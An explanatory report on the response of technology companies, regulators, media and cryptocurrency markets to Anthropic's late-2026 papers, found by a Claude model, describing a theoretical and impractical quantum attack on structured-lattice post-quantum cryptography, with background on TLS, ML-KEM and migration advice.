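# How technology companies and users responded to Claude's lattice cryptography finding

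## What Claude found and which protections it concerns

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest standards for protecting data online. An unreleased Claude model had found the results. One paper describes how a quantum computer, a machine that could solve a few kinds of problem far faster than ordinary computers, might in theory attack some lattice systems more efficiently than cryptographers had believed. The other three strengthen the case for a related group of lattice systems. The attack does not break any system in use, and in its present form it would not do so even on a large quantum computer.

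Technology companies and users responded anyway. Rumours had circulated for days before publication, and Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the US government had warned on 2 December about separate, still undisclosed discoveries that do affect cryptography now in use. Much of the public confusion came from conflating those discoveries with Claude's finding. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what cryptography does in an ordinary connection.

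### What happens when a banking app connects

When a customer opens a banking app in a café, the data travel through the café's Wi-Fi, the internet provider, international fibre-optic cables and a series of networks and routers (Ben-Sasson, 2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*). Anyone with access to a point on that route can copy the data. The phone and the bank share no secret beforehand, so they have to create one while an eavesdropper may be listening. The methods for doing this are called public-key cryptography.

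The phone first has to verify that it is connected to the bank. The bank keeps a private key on its servers and publishes a matching public key. A server can use the private key to compute a digital signature, a number that only the holder of that key can produce and that anyone can check against the public key. The server also sends a certificate to show that the public key belongs to the bank. The certificate is signed by a company that checks who owns which website, and the phone came with a list of such companies already installed.

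The second job is key agreement. In the classical version, each side picks a fresh random number, computes a value from it and sends that value across. Each then combines its own random number with the value it received, and both arrive at the same result. The eavesdropper has seen only the two values, and getting from them to the result means solving a very hard mathematical problem. (In the current version of TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, the key-agreement messages actually travel first and the server then signs them, so that nobody in the middle can substitute values of his own.)

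The phone and the bank now share a secret key, which they use with a cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), to scramble the password, the balance and every payment instruction. The same key unscrambles them at the other end.

A large quantum computer would break the first two steps. Most signatures and, until recently, most key agreements have used RSA or elliptic curves, the classical public-key methods. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and Naru News' *What is lattice-based cryptography?* explains that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method from the 1990s, would do this on a large enough machine. A version of the same algorithm would break elliptic curves. No one has publicly shown a machine that large. AES is much safer, because the best general quantum method for guessing a key reduces the number of guesses only to its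 square root. With a 256-bit key, that leaves about 2^128 steps, or roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros, which is out of reach.

This is why the replacement programme, which engineers call migration, covers signatures and key agreement but leaves AES in place. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the US government's version in October. It identifies which existing methods are vulnerable to quantum computers and which new ones products and services will have to adopt.

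The two endangered steps differ in when they can fail. Someone who records the café connection today captures both the key-agreement messages and the scrambled data. If she gets hold of a quantum computer in 2035, she can use the recording to work out the shared key and read everything, and nothing the bank does in 2035 will stop her. Cryptographers call this strategy harvest now, decrypt later. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This matters little for a one-time passcode, which is worthless within minutes, but more for a medical file or a diplomatic cable, which may be worth reading after decades.

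By contrast, a forger has to imitate the bank's signature during the connection itself, because that is when the phone checks it. Someone who learns to do this in 2035 cannot go back and impersonate the bank in 2026. Signatures therefore need replacing before a quantum computer exists, and key agreement needs replacing earlier than that, by as many years as the data must stay secret. But a machine that will accept software updates under one fixed signing key for the next twenty years needs a safe signature method when it is bought. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA's warning included equipment on sale today that may be impossible to secure later.

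Companies' deployments so far reflect this difference in urgency. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits observed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that most web servers and browsers already run the new standard for key agreement, while support for the new signatures is only beginning.

### Lattice problems and the two standards

Post-quantum cryptography is public-key cryptography that runs on ordinary phones and servers but should withstand an attacker with a quantum computer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the US standards and, in practice, much of the world's. NIST (2024) announced its first three finished post-quantum standards on 13 August 2024. ML-KEM, for key agreement, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, are both based on lattices. The third, SLH-DSA, is also for signatures but uses a different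 kind of mathematics.

A lattice is a regular pattern of points. If you draw two arrows from one spot on a sheet of paper, the places you can reach by taking whole steps along them, forwards or backwards, form a lattice. If you then put a dot somewhere between these points, you can see at once which point is nearest. In several hundred dimensions, with long arrows that point in almost the same direction, nobody knows a way to find the nearest point in any reasonable time.

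ML-KEM's form of the problem is easier to see as a set of equations. In a small example, the secret numbers are x = 4 and y = 7, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Then 3x + 5y gives 13, 6x + 2y gives 4, and 9x + 11y gives 11. School algebra is enough to recover x and y from those results, so the owner of the secret adds a small random error to each and publishes 14, 4 and 10. The usual method of solving equations, multiplying them and subtracting one from another, now magnifies the errors until they hide the answer. An attacker can still try every pair of values when there are only two unknowns, but the smallest version of ML-KEM has 512 and takes remainders after division by 3,329. The exact results would correspond to a lattice point and the published ones to a spot nearby, so finding the secret amounts to finding the lattice point nearest that spot. Cryptographers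 call this problem learning with errors, or LWE.

The multipliers (3 and 5, 6 and 2, and so on) are public. Filling 512 equations with 512 unrelated multipliers each takes 262,144 numbers, but ML-KEM needs only 1,024. It divides the table of multipliers into blocks of 256 by 256, and within each block a single line of numbers determines all the others by a fixed shifting rule. A lattice with this kind of pattern is called *structured*, and one without it is called *unstructured*, or generic. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use a type of structured lattice called a module lattice.

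The pattern makes key agreement faster and its messages smaller. FrodoKEM, the best-known key-agreement method on unstructured lattices, has a public key of 9,616 bytes in its smallest version, compared with 800 bytes for the smallest ML-KEM. A key twelve times larger is a serious burden for a busy server that answers millions of phones.

The pattern also gives an attacker something extra to work with, which had worried some cryptographers for years. Five months before Anthropic's announcement, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued that ideal lattices, the simplest structured kind, were already so damaged that no expert would now advocate building on them. It also criticised a well-known 2012 security proof for a close relative of ML-KEM's problem, because the proof assumes that ideal-lattice problems are hard. However, as Ryan notes, the most practical attacks on lattice systems ignore the pattern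 and treat a structured lattice as a generic one. The worry was reasonable, but nobody had used the pattern to build a better attack on the standards.

### The attack and its scale

Claude had found weaknesses in lattice systems before. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its researchers, working with the model Claude Mythos Preview, had developed an improved attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was then a candidate for standardisation. HAWK was not in use, but the November result concerns the family of lattices that underlies standards already in use.

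The first of the four lattice papers gives a quantum algorithm that uses the structured pattern. Anthropic released the papers with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), from the blog Number 10, points out that a correct proof that a method is asymptotically faster does not enable anyone to break a code in practice.

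"Asymptotically" means "once the problem is large enough", so an asymptotically faster method can still be slower on smaller problems. As an invented example, suppose an old method needs 2^n steps for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 2^(40 × L × L), where L is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach n. For n = 256, L is 8, so the old method takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^2560. For n = 65,536, L is 16, so the old method takes 2^65,536 steps and the new one takes only 2^10,240. The new method would be a great mathematical advance, but it wouldn't help an attacker whose target has size 256.

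Anthropic's algorithm is of this type, though its running time is far more complicated. That time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than the running time of algorithms that make a problem easy, but much more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had counted on. The algorithm's advantage appears only when the blocks are large, and the standards fix the block size. Ryan gives the sizes in the standardised lattice schemes as 256, 512 or 1,024, all much too small for the advantage to appear. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use 256 and add blocks when they need more security. Increasing the number of blocks along a side, called the rank, makes the new attack much slower.

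That last detail changed how at least one expert read the result. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works on quantum computing, wrote about it on 30 November, when only the main paper's title was public. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he said the algorithm appeared impractical even on a large quantum computer. After the paper came out, he added an update, which Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. He wrote that the most important new information was how steeply the computation required rises with the rank, and that the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether someone can make that increase less steep.

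The best public source for a numerical estimate is the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its launch on 29 November, the day before the papers appeared. Its 21 members, most of them at universities, serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break in a cryptographic system and whom to tell. Anthropic had sent drafts to several of them on 16 November, two weeks before publication.

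CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". In a footnote, CIRG gives 2^1000 as an example of a number still *far below* the quantum operations the attack would need, for the smallest versions of both standards and on assumptions that favour the attacker. News reports picked up this figure. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, described the requirement as no less than a 302-digit number, which is a weaker claim than CIRG's.

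2^1000 is about 10^301, a 1 followed by 301 zeros. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every one of those atoms were a quantum computer that had performed a billion operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed fewer than 10^107 operations. Completing 2^1000 operations would take more than 10^194 such universes, and CIRG considers 2^1000 much too low a figure. An MIT cryptographer told reporters that the attack would take quantum computers "larger than the Earth", which is, if anything, an understatement. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) put that comparison under its headline.

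The attack is also less practical than the older attacks on ML-KEM, which are themselves infeasible. NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which has about 3 × 10^38 possible keys. The older attacks require roughly that much work, but they run on ordinary computers, where each operation is far easier to perform than on a quantum computer.

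All these figures describe the algorithm as it stood at the end of November. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack before estimating the resources it would need, so its members had already looked for some of the easy improvements. But two weeks is a short time, and cryptographic attacks have often improved after publication.

### What Anthropic, the review group and NIST concluded

Anthropic said that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. It had tested whether the method could become a threat to widely deployed systems and concluded that it could not. However, Reuters, as quoted by Tsai, reported that the company had lowered its "long-term confidence" in the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Otto reports that Anthropic still counts both among the strongest public-key methods available. The company published the papers so that outside researchers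 could check the work.

The other three papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattice systems, which are slower. Anthropic said it had found no better quantum attack on these systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure, though the evidence is hard to weigh without knowing how thorough the search was. CIRG seems to recognize this, because it asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

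CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the current standards but will probably improve soon. It leaves open whether the improvements will make the sizes in real use easier to attack or only speed up the method at sizes nobody uses. The panel's impartiality is open to question because two of its members, Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky, co-wrote the 2012 paper that the cr.yp.to blog criticizes, and several others have built careers on lattices. But they are also the people best placed to judge the result, and a panel trying to protect its own field would be unlikely to volunteer that the attack will probably get better.

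Its first piece of advice is to continue the migration. A company that put off ML-KEM because of the lattice papers would stay with RSA and elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack requires.

CIRG recommends that organisations adopting the standards use the highest security level each application can support. Higher levels use more blocks and so have a higher rank, which increases the computation needed for both the old attacks and the new one. CIRG also recommends two precautions that appear repeatedly in the companies' responses.

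A hybrid key agreement runs two methods side by side, usually an elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM, and mixes both results into the final key, so an attacker has to break both. If someone found a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, the connection would still be as safe as it was before ML-KEM existed. The pairing helps much less against the attack in the lattice papers, because that attack needs a quantum computer, and one powerful enough to run it could also break the elliptic-curve method. CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations, which could include a lattice method paired with another kind of post-quantum method. That hybrid would hold against a quantum computer as long as either method did.

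The other precaution is crypto-agility. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines it as the capabilities an organisation needs to replace and adapt cryptographic algorithms in its software, hardware and infrastructure without losing security or interrupting its work. A bank with an agile app can change the key-agreement method through an update that customers never notice, but if the method is fixed in a chip inside a payment terminal, the bank has to replace the terminal.

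Agility helps only if there is another algorithm to change to. For signatures there is SLH-DSA, which does not use lattices and has been a finished standard since 2024. For key agreement NIST has chosen a backup called HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, but Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reported on 4 December that its standard was still unfinished. NIST therefore has no finished alternative to lattices for key agreement, the step exposed to harvest now, decrypt later. CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies prioritise standardising further designs, of diverse kinds, even if they are less efficient.

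On 3 December, NIST said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards" (NIST, 2026). It asked organisations to aggressively speed up their planned migration, beginning with high-risk and critical systems. For most, this means adopting ML-KEM and ML-DSA sooner than they had intended. NIST also said that it and cryptographers generally should re-evaluate existing projections because AI is producing ever more capable tools for analysis.

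## The public alarm: rumours, headlines and cryptocurrency prices

The public alarm began days before Anthropic published anything, and at first concerned RSA, which the lattice papers do not affect. On 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" Anthropic and OpenAI had one or more "bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He trusted his sources but had not seen the work. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) describes how the remark soon grew into a rumour that an AI lab had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA.

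The rumour came to centre on RSA-2048, a common key size whose public key contains a 617-digit number. It was somewhat plausible because a mathematician at Anthropic had recently proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and one of the company's engineers had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. The factoring was a weaker precedent than it sounds, because the engineer did it by coordinating a lot of computing power, without a new algorithm. Security news had also been bad all month. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, mentions hacked supermarket fridges in France and a cyberattack that partly shut down Ghana's financial system.

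On Thanksgiving, *Nature* ran a headline asking whether AI had "just cracked Internet encryption". The next day, Aaronson narrowed his claim, writing that the breakthrough he had specific information about "will not lead to imminent danger for any currently deployed cryptosystems". A fair correction was available by Saturday, 28 November, when a draft fact-check, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), rated the evidence as low because the rumour had no named source and nobody had published a method or broken a real key.

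The rumour kept growing anyway. Over the weekend an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, linked to a page on the website of CIRG, the new cryptographers' review group. The page was a placeholder for a statement that "has not been published yet". Elon Musk replied on X to a claim that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048, writing that he had "heard this from a few people".

On Monday 30 November the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, told Reuters that its cryptography experts were "reviewing the matter intensively" and that it would not comment further until they had finished. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported the statement and noted that outside experts were sceptical. The agency had found nothing and made no claim. But the headline on Tangermann (2026), *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability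 at a Top AI Lab*, described the agency as warning that RSA might have been cracked, which made its check of the rumour look like evidence that the rumour was true.

### The correction on 30 November

News reports gradually corrected the rumours over the same day. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption. *Wired* suggested, based on documents already in circulation, that the announcement concerned lattices and was unrelated to RSA.

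Once the papers were out, people who had read them could speak more freely. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, the MIT cryptographer who made the comparison with a computer larger than the Earth, told the US broadcaster NPR that the findings were no reason to panic about the encryption that protects systems such as banking. Three independent researchers who had reviewed the main paper also told NPR that the attack was impractical. Inquisitr, which collected these reactions, added that the results affect only lattice-based encryption, not RSA, and that a fairly simple change to some closely related lattice methods could protect them against the attack.

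Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had also read the work before publication, wrote on X that the result "seems to have been entirely discovered by prompting Claude". How the result was discovered has no bearing on which systems are at risk, but someone worried about a bank account could easily have found the comment more alarming than reassuring.

These people could say that the lattice papers contained no result about RSA, but they could not rule out that some lab had a separate, unpublished one. Two days later the US government announced that there were undisclosed discoveries about cryptography now in use. No public evidence shows whether the RSA rumour was a garbled account of those discoveries or simply wrong.

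### "Crack" in the headlines

Most large news organisations had the facts roughly right on 30 November, but many put the word "crack" in the headline. CBS, NPR and the Associated Press wrote that Anthropic had found a "theoretical" way to crack encryption, and the AP specified encryption "that protects the internet". Politico's headline mentioned "cracks in advanced encryption". The Guardian left out "theoretical" and wrote that Anthropic "has cracked" a form of advanced encryption.

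In ordinary English, cracking a code means being able to read the messages, and the word "theoretical" alone doesn't really correct that impression. Cryptographers take it to mean that no machine will ever run the attack as it stands, but other readers may well think it means nobody has tried it yet.

The articles under the headlines sometimes encouraged that reading. According to Inquisitr, Politico explained that Anthropic called the findings theoretical because its models could solve only some of the equations needed to break the standards. That explanation suggests the attack was incomplete, whereas the review group objected to the size of the computation. Even reassuring coverage could give the wrong reason. Grigera Naón (2026) wrote in *Bitcoin gets a respite, rallies past $60,000 as it dodges quantum threats* that the finding is not a real-world danger because no quantum computer powerful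 enough exists *yet*, but on the review group's figures, a machine the size of the observable universe would not be enough.

Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* avoided the word "crack" in its headline and reported the technical limits well. But its opening paragraph described the earlier speculation as mainly about the lattice standards, when most of it had been about RSA. A reader would conclude that the rumour had been largely true.

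Other editors presented the story without alarm. *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits* (Betz, 2026) led with experts urging companies not to delay their upgrades, which is close to the review group's advice. In Germany, where the BSI's statement had lent the rumour some official credibility, Rhein-Zeitung ran the headline *Gerüchte um geknackte Verschlüsselung entkräftet* (2026), or "Rumours of cracked encryption refuted".

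There was also a backlash. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, called the release a "total nothing burger", one day after writing about an apocalyptic vulnerability. This goes too far, since Anthropic had lowered its own long-term confidence in both standards. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, accused staff at Anthropic and OpenAI of knowingly causing harm with vague and ominous statements. His criticism of the placeholder link is fair, because an Anthropic employee shared it before anyone could read the statement behind it. His claim that the scare was a deliberate stunt is less convincing, because the rumour was already circulating and Anthropic never claimed to have broken RSA. Walsh also complains that security staff had to drop other work to answer questions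 from customers, partners and journalists, which is quite plausible, but he gives no figures.

### How the US warning confused matters

According to Monday's headlines, Claude had cracked the new encryption. On Wednesday 2 December the US government warned about the undisclosed discoveries. The NSA said that the old encryption was also at risk, and that operators of national security systems should hurry to adopt the new kind. Someone who took both stories at face value would conclude that no encryption was safe.

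Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems*, told confused readers that they were not alone. The advice to switch still makes sense, because the published attack on the new standards is impractical and the government considered the discoveries about existing systems serious enough to speed up their replacement. Even so, the NSA and two other government bodies said the same day that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to today's cryptography. Other public messages were less reassuring. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote on X the next day that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details.

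Withholding details was defensible. Before the lattice papers came out, the cryptographer Yu Yu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University had told *Nature* that a company with a practical attack should reveal that the attack exists, keep the method secret and give the world time to migrate. The US warning came close to following this advice, but when details are withheld, outsiders can't check rumours about them.

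A new rumour appeared on Friday 4 December, when Martin Shkreli, an investor and former drug-company executive, wrote on X that OpenAI had given US intelligence agencies a proof that P = BQP. This would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem a quantum computer can, so RSA and elliptic curves would be at risk even without a quantum computer. OpenAI denied it within hours. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, added that the rumour should not distract from the government's advice to speed up migration. Shkreli said in his defence that he had got a phone call and "reported what i heard", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

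### Bitcoin before and after the warning

Bitcoin's price is the best-documented measure of the alarm. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, so a break in classical public-key cryptography could let a thief spend other people's coins. The lattice papers do not concern those signatures.

Bitcoin's price was already falling when the rumours started. It had reached a record of more than $126,000 in October 2025. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, traces the recent decline to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October 2026. Interest rates were also rising, and Grigera Naón reports that investors withdrew a record $5.8 billion from US Bitcoin funds in November.

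Over the rumour weekend Bitcoin dipped to just under $58,000. Encryption was only one of the worries, since a token issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, lost half its value around the same time. On Tuesday 1 December, the morning after the lattice papers appeared, Bitcoin gained more than 4% and reached nearly $61,000. The Jerusalem Post's *Bitcoin climbs above $61,000, but market still under heavy pressure* attributed the recovery to Anthropic's clarification, though a rise in the stock market that day probably contributed. A recovery after the papers is what one would expect if traders had feared something worse.

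The large fall came on Thursday 3 December, after the US warning, when Bitcoin dropped almost 14%. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) gives the low as $50,926. The price then recovered to $54,264.75, still more than 8% down, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the cryptocurrency investment firm CoinShares, told CNBC that fears about cryptographic security after the NSA's warning explained a significant part of the selling. Other markets' behaviour supports him. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026), from a small commentary site, notes that stocks were flat that day and gold rose, so a general flight from risky investments is not an obvious explanation.

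Automatic selling, which did not depend on anyone's view of cryptography, made the fall steeper. Many cryptocurrency traders borrow money to make larger bets, and exchanges close their positions without asking when prices move too far against them. These liquidations came to more than $2.2 billion across the cryptocurrency market in 24 hours.

Bitcoin went below $50,000 on Friday and fell to $40,906.74 early on Saturday 5 December, its lowest since January 2024 and about a third below Tuesday's high. This second fall is harder to explain. Shkreli's post appeared on Friday afternoon, and the bank Standard Chartered cut its 2027 forecast the same day from $200,000 to $100,000, partly because Bitcoin has no central authority to coordinate an upgrade. The price kept falling after OpenAI's denials, so the false rumour was probably not the only cause.

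Several people in the industry thought the market had overreacted. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the exchange Coinbase, wrote that there was no immediate threat, and Butterfill told clients that nobody had demonstrated an attack that compromises Bitcoin. Both men work for companies that depend on confidence in cryptocurrency, but no such attack had been made public by 5 December.

### Other shares, and what consumers did

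Figures for other investments are less complete. Anthropic's own shares rose by more than 15% on 30 November and held most of that gain the next morning. Tangermann thinks investors were betting that the company had a model able to break the web's security. That may be so, but Anthropic also announced a six-week pause in developing its next model that day, so the rumour's effect is hard to isolate. Three makers of quantum computers, IonQ, Rigetti and D-Wave, each fell more than 10% on 4 December after Shkreli's post. The link is easier to believe there, because proof that ordinary computers could do the same work would remove the main reason to buy a quantum one.

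Data on security companies' shares is limited. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says He's Heard an AI Lab May Have Cracked* that Coinbase's shares and cybersecurity funds moved in opposite directions on 30 November. The lattice papers had not yet come out, so this could only have been a reaction to the rumour. No reliable figures have emerged for security companies' shares after the papers or after the US warning.

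No polling firm, search company or app store appears to have published figures on consumers' reactions by 5 December, so it is unknown whether people changed passwords, installed different messaging apps, moved money out of online accounts or ignored the news. Bitcoin prices do not show how consumers reacted, because they reflect the decisions of traders and funds, along with the automatic sales, and most people who use a banking app own no Bitcoin. The record withdrawals from Bitcoin funds are also poor evidence of fear about encryption, since most of November had passed before Aaronson wrote his post.

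## Security firms' first answers to the lattice papers

Some of the security firms' customers were already running ML-KEM and others were about to install it. Both groups wanted to know whether to continue. None of the firms that replied on 30 November and 1 December advised customers to stop, though some gave better reasons than others.

### Cloudflare's reply on the first evening

Cloudflare sits between millions of websites and their visitors, and handles key agreement with the visitors' browsers on the websites' behalf. Its *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) went online at 8.04 pm US Eastern time on 30 November, the same evening as the lattice papers. The question mattered a lot to the company because 73% of the human (non-bot) traffic to its network already used post-quantum encryption, by its own count, which the security firm Latacora cites in *The post-quantum right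 answers for December 2026* (2026).

Cloudflare told customers that their data and connections were still safe, because the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy and needs quantum computers that don't exist. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (anoni.net community, 2026) reports Cloudflare's estimate that the attack needs at least billions of logical qubits, while today's machines have thousands of qubits. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer's memory, and a logical qubit is a reliable one, usually built from many error-prone ones. Today's machines therefore fall short by a factor of about a million, and probably much more.

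The lack of a large enough quantum computer is the weaker of Cloudflare's two reasons. RSA and elliptic curves are also safe from quantum attack only because nobody has built such a machine, and companies are migrating away from them because they no longer want to depend on that. Someone who records a hospital's traffic today can wait for the machine and decrypt the traffic then. Waiting doesn't help if the computation would outlast the galaxy, so the important difference between ML-KEM and the methods it replaces is how long the attack would take.

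Cloudflare also called the research "purely theoretical", which fairly described the attack as published but left out CIRG's expectation that it would improve.

The company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, sounded much less relaxed in an interview on 1 December, reported two days later in *‘This isn’t over’* (Nolan, 2026). He said AI was on course to break some of the mathematics that keeps the internet secure, and the scare that week was only the start. The two messages are compatible, since the blog post concerned one published attack and Prince was talking about attacks nobody had yet published. But a customer who read both might reasonably have wondered which to act on.

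### Trail of Bits: "do nothing"

Trail of Bits, which reviews other companies' software for security flaws, published a question-and-answer page on the afternoon of 1 December. Ryan, who wrote it, said that researchers have a new line of attack to study. Ryan advised companies that run post-quantum cryptography to treat the result as early notice that standards bodies may or may not change their recommendations, and said everyone else can ignore it for now.

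Ryan covered ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, another lattice signature method that NIST has chosen, whose security depends on a related problem called NTRU. Asked whether the result breaks the three methods, he answered "Not yet" and added that cryptographers should reassess how strong their keys are. His reassurance is slightly weaker for FN-DSA because CIRG's published estimate of the work an attack would take covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For FN-DSA, he relies on the general point that the blocks in the standards are far too small for the new method to gain anything.

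His advice to companies already using any of the three was "Right now, do nothing." Keeping the same algorithms and keys adds no risk, he wrote, whereas a company that hurries to replace them may make a mistake that exposes its data. For example, if an administrator removes ML-KEM from a web server's list of permitted methods but leaves an elliptic-curve method, every later connection will use that alone, and nobody will get a warning. If she removes too much, some customers can't connect at all. Replacing a private key is also risky, because somebody has to generate the new one, copy it to the right machines and keep it off the wrong ones.

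Ryan's advice is more credible because his employer makes its money from security work, and he was telling potential clients that there was none to do. For the longer term, he advised them to prepare for a new key size or algorithm in case standards bodies withdraw the current ones.

Companies about to deploy the three methods got a less definite answer. Ryan told them to watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies, and said that sorting the matter out would take weeks or months. He did not recommend cancelling deployments, and wrote that all three methods "still have solid foundations". Managers who wanted to postpone an expensive project could still have cited his advice to wait for guidance. NIST largely removed that justification on 3 December, when it stood by its standards and asked organisations to speed up. The deeper reassessment Ryan had in mind will take longer.

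The page also discusses alternatives that do not use lattices. SLH-DSA was ready for signatures, but HQC, the backup for key agreement that Otto pointed to on the night of the release, was still unfinished. Waiting for it would have meant staying on elliptic curves.

### Other firms and the trade press

Firms that wrote after the US warning of 2 December took the same view of the lattice papers. Latacora called the main paper an impressive academic result and "certainly no reason to avoid rolling out" post-quantum methods. In 2024 it had recommended turning on post-quantum key agreement, and it saw no reason to change that advice. GitGuardian, which looks for passwords and keys left exposed in software, was blunter. In *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA*, Ferry (2026) answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether companies should move away from lattices.

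Ferry also published a figure for the private keys that GitGuardian observed in November 2026. Fewer than 1% were post-quantum, and the rest were 55% RSA and 45% elliptic-curve. The post-quantum share is far below Cloudflare's 73%, probably because the two companies are counting different things. In key agreement, a browser and a server usually make fresh keys for each connection and discard them afterwards, so those keys rarely end up in a file where GitGuardian could find them. The keys people do store are mostly for signing and logging in. Together, the figures suggest that key agreement on the web has largely moved to post-quantum cryptography, while almost everything else has barely begun to.

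The trade press mostly treated the papers as a matter for companies already planning a migration. *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (Jungco, 2026) told security teams that the current standards hold and presented the news as a reason to run checks during the migration. Other reports went further. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that industry experts thought the findings showed a need to accelerate the migration.

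That conclusion doesn't follow from the lattice papers alone, because a result that slightly weakens the case for the new methods isn't a reason to install them sooner. The argument needs a further premise, for instance that AI will soon find better attacks on the old methods too. On 1 December, as far as the public knew, that was a guess. The US warning a day later gave it much firmer support, but this support came from discoveries unrelated to the lattice papers, as Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) later confirmed in a joint statement.

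### Why stopping would have been worse

The argument for continuing with ML-KEM starts from the fact that when a server's owner switches it off, connections use an elliptic-curve method instead. At the start of a connection, the browser lists the key-agreement methods it supports and the server picks one from those it accepts. The page still loads without the post-quantum option, and the padlock looks the same as before.

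The connection is then exposed to a much easier attack. In an earlier post, Cloudflare relayed an estimate that a quantum computer would need only about 10,000 qubits to break P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Those qubits would also have to work together reliably for long enough. Even so, 10,000 is close to the size of existing machines, unlike billions of logical qubits. CIRG bases its advice not to delay on this comparison.

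A company also could not protect data sent during the pause by turning ML-KEM back on later. If a hospital had turned it off on 1 December and back on in June, anyone recording its traffic would have kept six months of patient files protected only by elliptic curves.

The case for keeping ML-KEM is even stronger for a company that uses a hybrid, because the elliptic-curve half keeps working even if ML-KEM fails. The only drawbacks are the extra overhead and the chance of programming errors. A company that relies on ML-KEM or ML-DSA alone has to judge whether lattices are safer than the classical methods. On the published evidence, they clearly are safer against quantum attacks. On 1 December the answer was less obvious for attacks by ordinary computers, because RSA and elliptic curves had survived decades of attempts to break them and ML-KEM was newer.

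### The doubts about structured lattices

Some cryptographers had argued for years that structured lattices were less well understood than their supporters claimed. Daniel J. Bernstein, who writes the cr.yp.to blog, complained in June 2026 that supporters narrowed their claim whenever someone found a problem.

One of Bernstein's examples is a system for computing on data while it stays encrypted, which Craig Gentry presented in 2009 in a paper that has been cited more than 14,000 times. The system used ideal lattices, and its usual version has the same sort of pattern as ML-KEM. Bernstein pointed out weaknesses in the underlying problems in 2014, and later researchers went much further. A 2025 paper by Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song sets out a quantum attack that breaks that version of Gentry's system in polynomial time, so making the system larger would do little to protect it. Bernstein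 complained of "yet another narrowing" because supporters now restricted their claim to lattices of rank two or more, where the table of multipliers has at least two blocks along each side.

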